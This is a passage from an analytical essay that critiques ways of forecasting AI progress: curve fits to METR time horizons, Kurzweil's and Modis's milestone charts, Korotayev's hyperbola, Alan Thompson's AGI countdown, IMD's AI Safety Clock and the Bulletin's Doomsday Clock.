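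When the critic fitted the exponential to the horizons themselves, its total error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's 0.21. When he fitted both curves to the logarithms, the exponential again fit much better. The author accepted the correction and put a notice at the top of his post. He still thought there was reason to expect hyperbolic growth but agreed that the data so far didn't confirm it. The critic found the error because the author had published his code.

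Another warning sign in the original post was that the hyperbola kept fitting better as q rose, all the way to 40. The author capped q at 3 because he wanted the curve to reach infinity within a few months of the horizon reaching one month. But as q grows and T moves later in proportion, the formula approaches an exponential, just as (1 − x/q)^(−q) approaches e^x. So a curve close to an exponential already fitted the data better.

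Results from 2026 also count against the hyperbolas. The dates for q = 1, 2 and 3 have all passed, and METR's reported result for GPT-6 Astra is still finite, at about a working week. With q = 2 and T in early May 2026, the horizon should have been doubling every 26 days by early February. Instead, the doubling time was about two months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 (February), and about four months between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra (September). These estimates are noisy and come from different sets of tasks, so they can't rule out a gradual acceleration, but they do rule out a curve that should have reached infinity in May.

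### Four curves with nearly the same past

The LessWrong critic also tried a double exponential and an S-shaped curve on the same data. By eye, both fitted about as well as the exponential, but the double exponential predicted much faster growth and the S-shaped curve much slower growth. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem. Each curve gives a time horizon of 12 hours today, after doubling roughly every four months.

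| Curve | Two years ago | One year ago | In one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve with a ceiling of 120 hours | 12 minutes | 1.6 hours | 56 hours | 118 hours |
| Exponential | 11 minutes | 1.5 hours | 96 hours | 6,100 hours |
| Double exponential | 22 minutes | 1.8 hours | 117 hours | 48,000 hours |
| Hyperbola that reaches infinity in 4.8 years | 22 minutes | 1.8 hours | 123 hours | 210,000 hours |

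The four curves differ by no more than a factor of two over the past two years, which is about the error that METR expects from its choice of tasks alone. Three years from now, they range from three weeks of full-time work to more than a century. The double exponential and the hyperbola are practically identical up to today and still close a year from now, but only the hyperbola gives a date for a countdown. The choice of formula therefore determines most of the forecast, and a confidence interval calculated from any single curve would omit the uncertainty from that choice.

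Simulations of AI progress face the same choice when they assume that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last.

### When to expect a trend to bend

Nothing grows forever, so a curve of AI ability should flatten at some point. The physicist and forecaster Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that apparent exponentials in nature and technology are the early parts of S-curves. His standard example is the logistic curve, whose growth depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much remains:

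X = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. Well before the midpoint, the curve is almost exactly exponential. When the curve has reached a share p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 1 + p/(1 − p) times as high. At 13% of the ceiling, the exponential is 15% higher, which Modis thinks most people would call a clear separation.

That may be right for precise data, but METR's estimates are far from precise. If analysts can recognise a gap between the trend and the S-curve only once it reaches a factor of two, they won't notice the bend until the curve is at half its ceiling. Several models in a row below the trend would reveal the bend sooner, but seeing no bend today is weak evidence that the ceiling is far away.

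Modis also claims to know roughly how much growth remains. In his examples of American oil production, transistor counts and world population, a trend starts to have a serious effect on society when it has reached 7% to 13% of its ceiling. From there it can grow at most about 14-fold, which he considers far too little for a singularity. But he can calculate those percentages only by fitting an S-curve and accepting its ceiling, and data from a trend that is still rising exponentially don't determine that ceiling.

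His forecasts have a mixed record. World population growth has slowed much as his S-curve suggested, and IBTimes UK cites a United Nations projection of a peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. He did badly on internet use. In 2005 he expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% within ten years, then rise again later as poorer countries built networks. About three quarters of the world's population is online today. He also wrote in 2012 that transistor counts on Intel's processors would grow less than eightfold before levelling off. Intel's largest chips then had about three billion transistors. Ten years later NVIDIA's H100, a different type of chip, had 80 billion.

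Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, accepts that every exponential ends as an S-curve, or sigmoid, but objects to forecasters who assume the slowdown is about to begin. He cites official solar forecasts that kept predicting new installations would level off while installations kept growing, and United Nations projections that had falling birth rates flatten out years too early. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's data and predicted a slowdown, but the next model released exceeded their forecast.

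These cases show that people have often predicted too early that a curve would bend, but Alexander chose them to illustrate that error, so they don't show how common it is. Von Foerster's equation is an example of the opposite error, missing a bend.

Someone who understands what drives a trend, Alexander writes, can estimate when it will end. An epidemiologist can forecast the course of an epidemic from how easily the disease spreads and how many people are still susceptible. For trends that nobody understands he recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning is that an observer arrives at a random moment in the life of the process. If the process has lasted for a years, this gives:

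chance that it lasts at least r more years = a / (a + r)

Alexander dates the current AI trend to 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is then 2/9, or 22%, and it has an even chance of lasting another seven years. The result depends heavily on the starting date. The two-year chance falls to 12.5% if the trend began with the deep-learning breakthroughs of 2012, and rises to 50% if it began with the apparent acceleration of 2024.

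Lindy's Law would have failed badly in 1960. Von Foerster's data showed a trend that had held for 1,958 years, so the rule would have given a 97% chance that it would last the remaining 69 years to doomsday, but the growth rate peaked within five years. The trend depended on how many children couples would want, and two thousand years of population figures contained almost no information about that.

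## Kurzweil's chart of milestones leading to the singularity

Von Foerster fitted his curve to population estimates, but the inventor Ray Kurzweil built his best-known chart from historical events, which somebody has to choose. The chart, "Countdown to Singularity", appeared in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil defines the singularity as a period of technological change so rapid that it irreversibly transforms human life, and he expects it in 2045.

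The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, contains the chart. It plots about twenty events, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows the number of years since each event, and the vertical axis shows the number of years from that event to the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. The interval shrinks from two billion years between the first life and the first complex cells to 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Kurzweil takes the line as evidence of continual acceleration, with biological evolution leading directly into technology.

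A line with this slope means the time from each event to the next is a roughly constant share of the earlier event's age. A later chart in the chapter uses dates from Theodore Modis, the physicist who argues that exponentials turn into S-curves. The table shows some of his milestones, with ages counted back from 2000.

| Milestone | Years ago | Years to the next milestone | Share of its age |
|---|---|---|---|
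| Life on Earth | 4 billion | 1.9 billion | 48% |
| Cambrian explosion, first land plants | 430 million | 220 million | 51% |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 75% |
| Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Printing press, scientific method | 539 | 316 | 59% |
| Modern physics, radio, aeroplane | 100 | 50 | 50% |

For the first 26 of his 28 milestones, the share is always between 35% and 75%, and it averages about half.

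### Where the dates came from

Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, claims that all the data in the chapter's charts come from two of his articles. This seems right for the later charts but probably not for the first, which Kurzweil describes as his own view of the key developments. Kurzweil had also published a similar chart in 2001, before either article appeared. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, tried to reconstruct the first chart's data and found their source "entirely obscure".

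To show that the line doesn't depend on his choice of events, Kurzweil plots fifteen lists together, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Modis had collected fourteen of them, and by his account only twelve were independent. The other two were a list from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, which came without dates and which Modis dated himself, and a list of Modis's own guesses. The twelve strongly influenced both. Some sources were weak, such as an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Sagan's list covered the whole span from the Big Bang to the present and came with dates.

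The fifteenth list was Modis's average of thirteen of the others. Modis accuses Kurzweil of boasting about fifteen "independent" sources, but Kurzweil calls them "different" lists in his chapter, and the chart's legend includes both "Modis 2002" and "Modis 2003", so a careful reader could see that two of the lists came from Modis. The average still adds no evidence, because it is bound to agree with the lists it was calculated from.

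The line also can't be used to check whether the events are correctly identified, because swapping the labels of two events doesn't move any points on the chart. Modis's 2012 list, for example, puts the invention of agriculture 19,200 years ago and techniques for starting fire 11,000 years ago. Korotayev traces the date for agriculture to a misprint in one of the original articles, since the other article gives the two dates the opposite way round.

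### How memory alone can produce the line

Suppose the number of events that people remember from around T years ago is proportional to 1/T, so that they remember a tenth as many events per century from 10,000 years ago as from 1,000 years ago. If the density of remembered events is k/T per year, the number between a recent age A and an older age T is:

number of events = k × ln(T / A)

The event that follows the one at age T comes, on average, where this number reaches 1. That happens at A = T × e^(−1/k), which gives:

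time to next event = T − A = T × (1 − e^(−1/k))

The expression in brackets is a constant, so the time to the next event is proportional to T. On two logarithmic axes, this relationship plots as a straight line, and the intervals shrink towards zero at the present. The formula has no term for the true pace of history.

For example, if exactly one important event had happened every year for ten billion years, there would have been no acceleration. If the chance that people remember an event were one divided by its age in years, they would remember about 24 events, close to the 28 on Modis's list. The intervals between those events would vary by chance, but each would on average be half the age of the event that began it, as in Modis's data. A straight line would typically account for about 98% of the variation on the logarithmic chart.

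The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber considered this explanation for a pattern he had found himself, in which the intervals between major events in human history seemed to shrink towards zero around 2040. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he asks whether the impression is a by-product of how people allocate memory to the past. *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) proposes a general rule that people and history books give equal space to periods that grow exponentially longer the further back they lie. Equal space for each tenfold increase in age is equivalent to a density of 1/T. The rule would also explain why there have always been prophets who thought the end was near.

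Modis raised the same doubt about his own data. When someone told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, he wondered whether Thomas Edison, or people a thousand years from now, would agree. He concluded that fading memory "by itself would suffice" to explain the pattern. He recalls in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the editor of the book objected vehemently to the passage.

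History may still have accelerated. World population grew at a rising rate for much of the last two thousand years, and demographers can estimate it without deciding which events matter. That is better evidence of acceleration than the chart, because a chart of milestones would probably look much the same whether or not history had accelerated.

### Extending the line to the present

The blogger Kevin Drum agreed with Kurzweil that computers would become truly intelligent, but noticed that the line on the chart stopped about 30 years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Modis's dates give a similar result. If the interval before the next event is half of an event's age, a month-old invention should have a successor after two weeks,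 and a day-old invention after 12 hours.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly took the argument further in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argues that someone who drew the chart in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was happening then. Modis's list supports this. In 1800, the printing press was 339 years old, and the next milestone, the industrial revolution, had come 316 years after it, or 93% of that age. In 2000, the second-to-last milestone on the list was 50 years old, and the last had come 45 years after it, or 90%. Most older points barely move, because 200 years make little difference to the age of an event tens of thousands or millions of years ago. The chart for 1800 would therefore have been about as straight as Kurzweil's.

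In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) calls Drum's extension of the chart "utterly invalid". He argues that a trend can be extended only on a chart with a linear time axis, and only if nothing will stop the growth. He says his milestone charts are meant only to show that change has accelerated in the past. He had also told Drum by email that a logarithmic time axis can't go into the future.

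Kurzweil is right about the axis, since the present is at zero years ago and a logarithmic axis never reaches zero. But this means the chart can't include the future or count down to anything, so its title implies more than he claims for it. The date 2045 depends mainly on his separate projections of computing power. His reply also doesn't address the problem that selective memory could create the acceleration he says the charts demonstrate.

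Kelly's argument shows that nobody can read a date off the line, but AI could still change the world abruptly without any such curve. A reader made this objection when Kelly republished the essay, and in a reply that appears to be his, Kelly agreed that he had conflated accelerating growth with a sudden change of state.

### Korotayev's second list

Kurzweil's best defence is that people who worked separately produced similar lists. Korotayev has stronger evidence for this than Kurzweil offered. In 2003 the Russian physicist Alexander Panov presented a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the information revolution. Panov and Modis didn't know of each other's work. Modis used none of Panov's 30 references, 18 of which were by Russian scientists writing in Russian. The lists also differ considerably in content, and only one event has the same name and almost exactly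 the same date in both.

Korotayev first fitted a curve to the 27 of Modis's milestones that Kurzweil used, leaving out the Big Bang. He replaced the time to the next event with its inverse, the number of milestones per year, and found:

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

This is a hyperbola, like von Foerster's population curve. It gives a rate of about one milestone per thousand years around 29 CE and one per hundred years around 1829, and the rate becomes infinite in 2029. The same method applied to Panov's list gives a singularity around 2027.

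Korotayev shows that the exponential acceleration Kurzweil describes fits Modis's dates badly, explaining only 28% of the variation, compared with 99.9% for the hyperbola. According to Kurzweil's chapter, the rate of "paradigm shifts" is now doubling every decade. If it had always doubled that fast, the rate a thousand years ago would have been about 10^30 times lower, too low for the universe to have had even one milestone by then. The trend is therefore not a straight line on the linear time axis that Kurzweil recommends, so by his own rule he can't extend it.

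The agreement between Panov and Modis makes it very unlikely that the pattern comes from one person's preferences. But both men compiled their lists around 2000, so any tendency to remember recent events better would affect both lists. If the density of remembered events is proportional to 1/T, the formula has the same form as Korotayev's, but with the year of compilation in place of 2029. Separating the two explanations would therefore require data precise enough to distinguish 2000 from 2029.

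The milestones can't reliably date the singularity. Moving the end date by 29 years changes the distance to a milestone from 440 BCE by only about 1%, so the last few milestones determine the date. Korotayev's formula also gives a separate end date for each interval between milestones. The intervals that begin in 1777, 1900 and 1950 give 2030, 2003 and 2042. The interval after Modis's milestone of about 440 BCE gives roughly 1610, and the one after his milestone of 560 CE gives roughly 2410. This scatter is compatible with an end date of either 2000 or 2029.

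Korotayev thinks global development is more likely to start slowing down in 2029 than to explode. He cites as support the similar date that von Foerster calculated for world population. But population growth stopped following von Foerster's curve decades before that date, so the comparison gives little reason to trust the timing of either a slowdown or an explosion.

### Modis's own forecasts

Modis also used his milestones to make forecasts. He assumed that all milestones are equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the amount of change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. Under these assumptions, a milestone brings more change when the next one follows sooner. He fitted two curves to the amount of change, one that grows exponentially from milestone to milestone and one that follows the bell-shaped growth rate of an S-curve.

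The exponential version put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 there would be one every six days, and change would become infinite within another year. The S-curve version put the next milestone in 2033 and the one after it in 2078. Modis preferred the S-curve, partly because by 2012 there was no obvious candidate for a milestone in 2009. The S-curve's symmetry also implied that the universe would end in about 15 billion years, a conclusion he found "not really at odds with some scientific thinking".

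The exponential forecast has clearly failed, but the S-curve forecast is hard to test because Modis gave no criteria for recognising a milestone. He argued that people had recognised the importance of the internet and nuclear energy at once or even in advance. Yet he saw no candidate in 2012, the year of the breakthroughs in deep learning that led to today's AI. Deciding whether today's AI counts as a milestone is as subjective as Kurzweil's selection of events. If it counts, the milestone arrived about two decades before Modis's date of 2033, or about one decade before if ChatGPT's release in 2022 marks the start. Otherwise, the forecast remains open.

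His earlier review also put the next milestone between 13.4 and 38 years after 1995. The low figure was based on Kurzweil being right about where the present lies on the curve, and the high one on Modis's own S-curve. Modis considered the two to be in "good agreement" given how crude the methods were, although one points to 2008 and the other to 2033.

Modis's forecasts of internet use are much easier to check. In 2005 he claimed that use in the United States had already reached its ceiling of 72% of the population, but well over 90% of Americans are online today. His 33% ceiling for countries outside the United States and the European Union was fairly accurate for 2015, when the true share was probably between 35% and 40%. He expected slow growth over the next decade, but the share in those countries must now be around 70%, since about three quarters of all people are online. Modis was right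 that internet use has a limit, but he mistook the level it had reached for that limit. His argument against Kurzweil also depends on estimating a limit.

### Checking a milestone list

A reader can first ask who compiled a list and what they expected to happen next. Boyer, who compiled one of the fifteen lists, also named two future milestones: human activity devastates other species and the environment, and humans disappear. Much the same past events can therefore be listed as leading to extinction or to a singularity, depending on what the compiler expects.

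Older lists could help show whether the pattern comes from selective memory or real acceleration. If memory causes it, the intervals on a list compiled in 1900 should shrink towards 1900. If history really is converging on 2029, the intervals on an older list should point to roughly the same year, although less precisely. Testing this with world chronologies from earlier centuries would be far more informative than adding another modern list.

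Modis collected 302 entries and grouped them into milestones, using wider time periods for older events. One milestone combines the Cambrian explosion with the first trees, reptiles, insects and amphibians. These events span over 200 million years, about as long as the interval from that milestone to the next. Another combines radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane. Listing these inventions separately would split a 50-year interval into pieces of a few years each, and separating the ancient events would shorten the intervals there too. Grouping by periods that widen with age tends to produce evenly spaced points on a logarithmic chart.

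Omissions are the hardest flaws to see in a list of milestones. All 19 of Modis's milestones from 28.5 million years ago onwards concern apes, humans or human inventions. The list includes the first orangutan, presumably because orangutans are our relatives, but not the spread of grasslands, which transformed much of the Earth's land. A critic on the forum LessWrong similarly complains in *Review of Kurzweil: The Singularity Is Near* that Kurzweil chose technologies that fit his law of accelerating growth and didn't mention those that broke it. A reader can test a list for omissions by writing down ten important events from a period with few milestones and adding them to the chart.

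If a list includes predictions, it also matters who judges whether they came true. Kurzweil rated 89 of his own 108 predictions for 2009 "entirely correct" and only one simply wrong, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). For instance, he had predicted that people who speak different languages would commonly use translation software for phone calls, and he counted this as correct because smartphone apps for it had appeared at the end of 2009. An independent judge with written criteria might well have counted it as a miss.

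## Percentages and clock minutes set by judgement

Some trackers depend on their maker's judgement at every update, whereas Kurzweil judged his predictions once, after they had fallen due. The maker of such a tracker reads about a new AI system, decides how much closer it brings the milestone, and moves a percentage or a clock hand. *AGI.CLOCK* and Hendrycks and colleagues calculate their percentages from test results, so a reader can recalculate them. A reader can't recalculate a figure set by judgement, but can compare it with the maker's own definitions, thresholds and earlier figures.

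### Alan Thompson's countdown to AGI

Alan Thompson, an Australian AI consultant, writes the newsletter *The Memo* and runs *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*. The countdown shows a single percentage, which stood at 99% in November 2026, and a long log of dated announcements that he uses to justify it. Most entries link to a source, which makes his reasoning easier to check than that of most one-person trackers.

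| Date | Reading | Points gained since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 30% | |
| End of 2021 | 31% | 1 |
| End of 2022 | 39% | 8 |
| End of 2023 | 64% | 25 |
| End of 2024 | 88% | 24 |
| End of 2025 | 96% | 8 |
| November 2026 | 99% | 3 |

The log begins with 10% for the founders of the field, such as Alan Turing, and reaches 20% with Google's Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. The countdown's percentage has never fallen, and more recently it rose from 92% in March 2025 to 94% in April, 96% in November, 97% in January 2026, 98% in July and 99% in September.

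The yearly gain in Thompson's percentage has shrunk from about 25 points to three, but METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index show no such slowdown in AI over the same period. The more likely cause is the scale, which had only 12 points left at the end of 2024. Someone who never lowers the figure has to raise it in smaller and smaller steps or announce that AGI has arrived.

### The straight line to December 2026

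The countdown rose seven points in the 18 months from March 2025 to September 2026. At that pace, it would gain the last point in about two and a half months and reach 100%, which stands for AGI, around December 2026. The same calculation in July, when the reading was 98%, would also have given December.

Thompson's readers made similar extrapolations in 2023, and he still displays four of them. All four dates have passed.

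| Made in | Method | Date given for 100% | Reading at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4, given the log | 18 July 2025 | 94% |
| July 2023 | Polynomial regression | October 2026 | 99% |
| October 2023 | A reader's chart | July 2026 | 98% |
| December 2023 | GPT-4, given the log | 26 January 2025 | 88% |

The December forecast had the largest error. The countdown had just jumped from 56% to 64% in two months, and GPT-4 presumably extrapolated from that rise. The regression came within a point, but that is weak evidence for the method, because the countdown stood at 98% or 99% on almost every date in late 2026.

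Anyone who draws a straight line through these readings assumes that every point represents the same amount of work. Thompson doesn't claim that, and nothing in his log supports it.

### What an announcement is worth

The page gives no formula for converting an announcement into points. In 2022 Thompson added eight points for DeepMind's Gato, a single system that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. GPT-4 earned six points, and OpenAI's video generator Sora earned four. Two DeepMind systems that solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad earned one point. Models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad but earned nothing. GPT-6 Astra also earned nothing in September 2026, because by then Thompson had reserved the remaining points for physical dexterity, the senses and learning from experience.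 That policy is reasonable, but it's hard to see how Sora would have earned four points under it.

He did write down three thresholds in advance. At around 50%, the AI should be helpful, honest and harmless, with a focus on truthfulness. At around 60%, it should have an autonomous body controlled by a language model. At around 80%, it should pass a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which requires it to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. These thresholds could have given the countdown a partial rule, but the readings followed them only loosely.

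The countdown reached 50% in June 2023. Thompson didn't consider the truthfulness requirement met until October 2026, when the countdown was at 99%. His evidence was that Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave a false answer to only 15% of the test questions it couldn't answer correctly, and otherwise admitted that it didn't know. He added that people tell one or two lies a day on average. But lying in conversation is different from inventing facts in a test, so his evidence doesn't establish that the model is as truthful as the median person.

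The countdown reached 60% in December 2023, when Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. That percentage was the countdown's threshold for physical embodiment, but Gemini Ultra had no body. The log already included robots that used language models.

The 80% mark is the clearest example of a percentage set by judgement. Thompson raised the countdown from 76% to 81% in September 2024 because of OpenAI's o1, a language model that did very well on his own set of hard prompts. That month he also noted that a humanoid robot, 1X's NEO, had made coffee in an unfamiliar house, but he gave it no points and put a question mark after "navigate available tools". His checklist of human abilities lists coffee-making as not yet achieved in 2024 or 2025. By that checklist, the countdown was above 80% for more than a year before any machine passed the test that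 defined 80%.

Thompson declared the Wozniak test fulfilled "at scale" in September 2026, after the robotics company Figure had shown a humanoid tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes it had never seen. Figure didn't demonstrate coffee-making, and it reported a 56% success rate under all-or-nothing grading.

### Three definitions and a body

Thompson defines AGI in at least three ways. One definition is a machine that performs at the level of the median human. Another is a machine that understands the world as well as or better than *any* human, in practically every field, and can act on the physical world. His short version is a machine as good as or better than "a human" in every aspect. The median standard is by far the lowest. The "any human" standard is higher than his standard for superintelligence, which requires only the level of an expert in practically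 any field, so a machine could be superintelligent by his definition without being AGI.

The log mostly uses the median human as its standard, whom Thompson describes as a 30-year-old woman from India who speaks two languages, has an IQ of about 100, and can assemble IKEA furniture but can't build a house. He seems to apply this standard inconsistently. His checklist for 2026 gives AI a tick for assembling furniture, yet in his November log entries he keeps the countdown at 99% because no robot has done it. The checklist also has a tick for touch, defined as sensing temperature, texture and pressure, while another November entry describes temperature and texture as still open. The ticks for 2026 may be what he expects by the end of the year, in which case they should be labelled as forecasts.

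The requirement for a body is controversial. A reader objected that Stephen Hawking lost the use of his body without becoming any less intelligent. Thompson gives three replies:

- Intelligence may include the ability to deal with new or trying situations, and some of those are physical.
- Hawking had the full use of his body for more than two decades before his illness, and his later discoveries may have depended on that experience.
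- The major IQ tests for people under 18 include tasks with blocks, chips or cards.

The reply about Hawking's youth is the most interesting. If it is right, a mind may need physical experience to *develop* general intelligence, but Hawking didn't need to move to keep his. The IQ tests use blocks largely because they let children show their reasoning, so the tests don't make dexterity part of intelligence either. Thompson can still define AGI to include a body, since it's his word to define and much human work is physical. But that choice strongly affects what the countdown can measure. An AI that transformed mathematics and biology but did no physical work would leave it at 99%. Thompson keeps a separate checklist for superintelligence, and he wrote in 2026 that he was updating it more often than the countdown to AGI.

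In October 2025, Thompson published a critique of *A Definition of AGI*, in which Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 at 57%. His own countdown was at 95%. The paper leaves out physical skills, which Thompson found most lacking, and that by itself should make its score higher than his. Part of the gap comes from the human standard, which is a well-educated adult in the paper and the median person in Thompson's countdown. Another part comes from the weights. GPT-5's zero for memory storage lowered its score in the paper by 10 points, but when Google published research in November 2025 on a model that keeps learning after training, Thompson raised his countdown by only one point.

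He fairly objects that their psychological theory is itself contested. He also complains that one of them is a long-time critic of AI, but that doesn't affect whether the scores are right. His description of his own readings as "consistent, justified milestones" is hard to reconcile with the log.

### The last percentage point

Thompson has also substantially changed the requirement for the last point. In September 2026 he wrote that it was for assembling things in many fine steps "at average-human reliability". In October he wrote that it rested on "a single demonstration" of such assembly, which he said looked imminent.

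A result from Apple in the log gives some idea of how much harder average-human reliability is than a single demonstration. Apple's humanoid robot succeeded at 91% of single tasks, such as sitting down or pushing something, in homes that were new to it. It succeeded on 70% of chains of three tasks, close to the 75% expected if each task succeeded independently 91% of the time. Suppose a dresser takes 50 steps, each step works 91% of the time, and the robot can't correct its mistakes. It would finish about one dresser in 110. To finish nine out of ten, it would have to succeed at 99.8% of the steps, which means cutting its errors more than fortyfold. A company could produce the single demonstration with today's robot by filming attempts until one succeeded. Average-human reliability would require the fortyfold improvement, or a robot that is very good at noticing and undoing its errors.

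Other entries suggest that AI is better at working out how furniture goes together than at building it. Epoch AI photographed half-built IKEA items, some with deliberate mistakes, and asked models to find the errors or give the next step. GPT-6 Astra scored 80%, up from 28% for the best model ten months earlier. When the same model controlled robot arms, it put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but completed only 10% of insertions that needed millimetre precision, as fitting dowels does.

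So the countdown may reach 100% within weeks or stay at 99% for years, and a reader can't tell which from the percentage alone.

### IMD's AI Safety Clock

The business school IMD uses a clock face instead of a percentage. Midnight marks the point where "uncontrolled AGI" could do significant harm. IMD (2024) set the hand at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024 and has moved it forward four times.

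| Date | Minutes to midnight | Some of IMD's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Better language models, early AI agents |
| December 2024 | 26 | Advances in agents, open-source models, ties between AI companies and the military |
| February 2025 | 24 | Cheap open models such as DeepSeek's, more agents, American deregulation |
| September 2025 | 20 | GPT-5, agents in use across whole companies, AI weapons |
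| March 2026 | 18 | Agents in mainstream products, humanoid robots, the Pentagon's AI strategy |

IMD assesses three dimensions. Sophistication is how well AI reasons and solves problems, autonomy is how far it operates without people, and execution is its ability to act on the physical world, including infrastructure and weapons. Combining them is sensible, because a brilliant system that can only answer questions poses a limited risk, as does a simple one that runs a power grid under close supervision, but a brilliant system that runs the grid unsupervised poses a greater one.

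The team gathers its evidence with a "proprietary dashboard" that follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and adds desk research and expert opinion. IMD doesn't publish the dashboard, a score for any of the three dimensions, or a rule for turning scores into minutes. It also doesn't explain why the clock started at 29. Following thousands of feeds makes the team unlikely to miss an event, but it doesn't help them decide whether a new language model should move the clock by one minute or three. If the volume of coverage has any influence, the clock will partly follow the media's interest in AI, just as Pedersen's singularity date followed the number of papers on emergence.

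Regulation is supposed to slow the clock or turn it back. In the six months before March 2026, by IMD's account, the European Union began enforcing its AI law and the American standards agency NIST started work on rules for agents. Over the same months, the Pentagon pressed AI companies to remove safeguards. IMD moved the clock two minutes forward. That may have been the right balance, but the two minutes could be four forward and two back, or ten forward and eight back, so a reader who disagrees with IMD about the European law can't remove its effect and recalculate the time.

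IMD could also make much better use of its own advice to combine independent assessments by publishing the number of assessors and their individual readings. It currently publishes neither. A clock reading of 18 minutes would reflect broad agreement if six assessors had each put it between 17 and 19, but it would mean very little if their readings had ranged from 5 to 40.

### What a minute means

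The clock's minutes measure how much risk the team sees, not how much time is left. The clock advanced 11 minutes in 18 months and would reach midnight in about August 2028 at that rate, but that date is meaningless. The minutes aren't probabilities either, so a move from 20 minutes to 18 doesn't mean a disaster is 10% more likely.

IMD (2025) openly calls the clock a "signal of trends" and not a prediction of dates or events. On the clock's page, the team compares predicting uncontrolled AGI to betting on a lottery that may not have a winning ticket. But the 2025 article also describes the clock as an estimate of how close humanity is to a tipping point. A clock that only moves forward towards a named event looks like a countdown, and most people will see it in a headline without the disclaimer.

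Other clocks also show time to midnight, but on different scales. In February 2026 *The AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), run by a website called INHUMAIN.AI, stood at eight minutes to midnight, based on eight "risk dimensions". IMD's clock stood at 20 minutes, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had just set its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds. The three makers didn't necessarily disagree, since a minute on one clock has no fixed equivalent on another. Readings can be compared only within a single clock, and only if its makers keep to the same standard from year to year.

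### The Doomsday Clock and its critics

IMD modelled its clock on the Bulletin's, whose nearly 80 years of readings give a better idea of how such a clock behaves. The artist Martyl Langsdorf, who drew the Bulletin's clock for a magazine cover in 1947, put it at seven minutes to midnight because that looked good. Eugene Rabinowitch, a physicist who edited the Bulletin, then set the clock himself until his death in 1973. Since 2008 a board of specialists in nuclear technology, climate science and security has set it, according to Mint's *What is the Doomsday clock?* (2026). Readings from different years therefore reflect the judgement of an artist, a physicist or a committee, and the committee considers climate change, biology and AI as well as nuclear war.

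Unlike Thompson's and IMD's readings, the Doomsday Clock sometimes moves back. Mawson (2026), in *‘AI helped push us to 85 seconds to midnight’*, reports 27 changes since 1947, eight of them away from midnight. The most distant reading was 17 minutes in 1991, after the Cold War ended and the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to cut their arsenals. The public can therefore learn more from the Clock's movements than from those of a reading that only rises, which mainly show that time has passed.

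However, the Doomsday Clock, like Thompson's countdown, has little room left before its endpoint. With under two minutes left, the board now moves the clock by seconds, and the January 2026 change was only four seconds. In the 1990s, changes of several minutes were normal.

Mint describes the Doomsday Clock as a call to action, not a prediction, but critics doubt that it works even as a call to action. According to The Telegraph India's *Ticking Closer Towards Apocalypse*, some dismiss it as a stunt based on subjective assessments, and others fear that people will stop heeding repeated warnings of annihilation. Faster, Please!'s *The Doomsday Clock is a myth machine* argues that the settings have followed the anxieties of an elite at least as closely as they have followed danger. The hand moved away from midnight in the 1960s, despite several nuclear near-misses that decade, and towards it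 in the early 1980s in response to Ronald Reagan's rhetoric, though his strategy arguably helped to end the Cold War. The newsletter also complains that the Bulletin counts AI almost entirely as a threat and ignores uses such as balancing power grids that run on wind and solar energy.

The Reagan example is weaker than it looks, because a policy can be dangerous at the time and still turn out well, as a driver can overtake on a blind bend and get home safely. But by the same reasoning, no peaceful year could show that a reading was too close to midnight. Neither the critics nor the Bulletin can prove whether the clock is right, which is a serious weakness in something that so many people quote as a number.

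The Doomsday Clock also doesn't separate AI from other risks. Live Science's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight* (2026) lists AI's role in disinformation and its spread through the armed forces among the board's concerns, along with the arms race, the climate and "mirror life", a hypothetical kind of organism built from mirror-image molecules. The Bulletin publishes one reading for all of them, so readers can't tell how much of the four-second change is due to AI.

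### The incidents of summer 2026

These clocks can sometimes be checked against events. In March 2026, IMD (2026) wrote that the clock's next move would probably depend less on another powerful model than on whether AI crossed certain thresholds. Signals to watch included leading models starting to coordinate with other AI systems, and agents working continuously across organisations with minimal human oversight.

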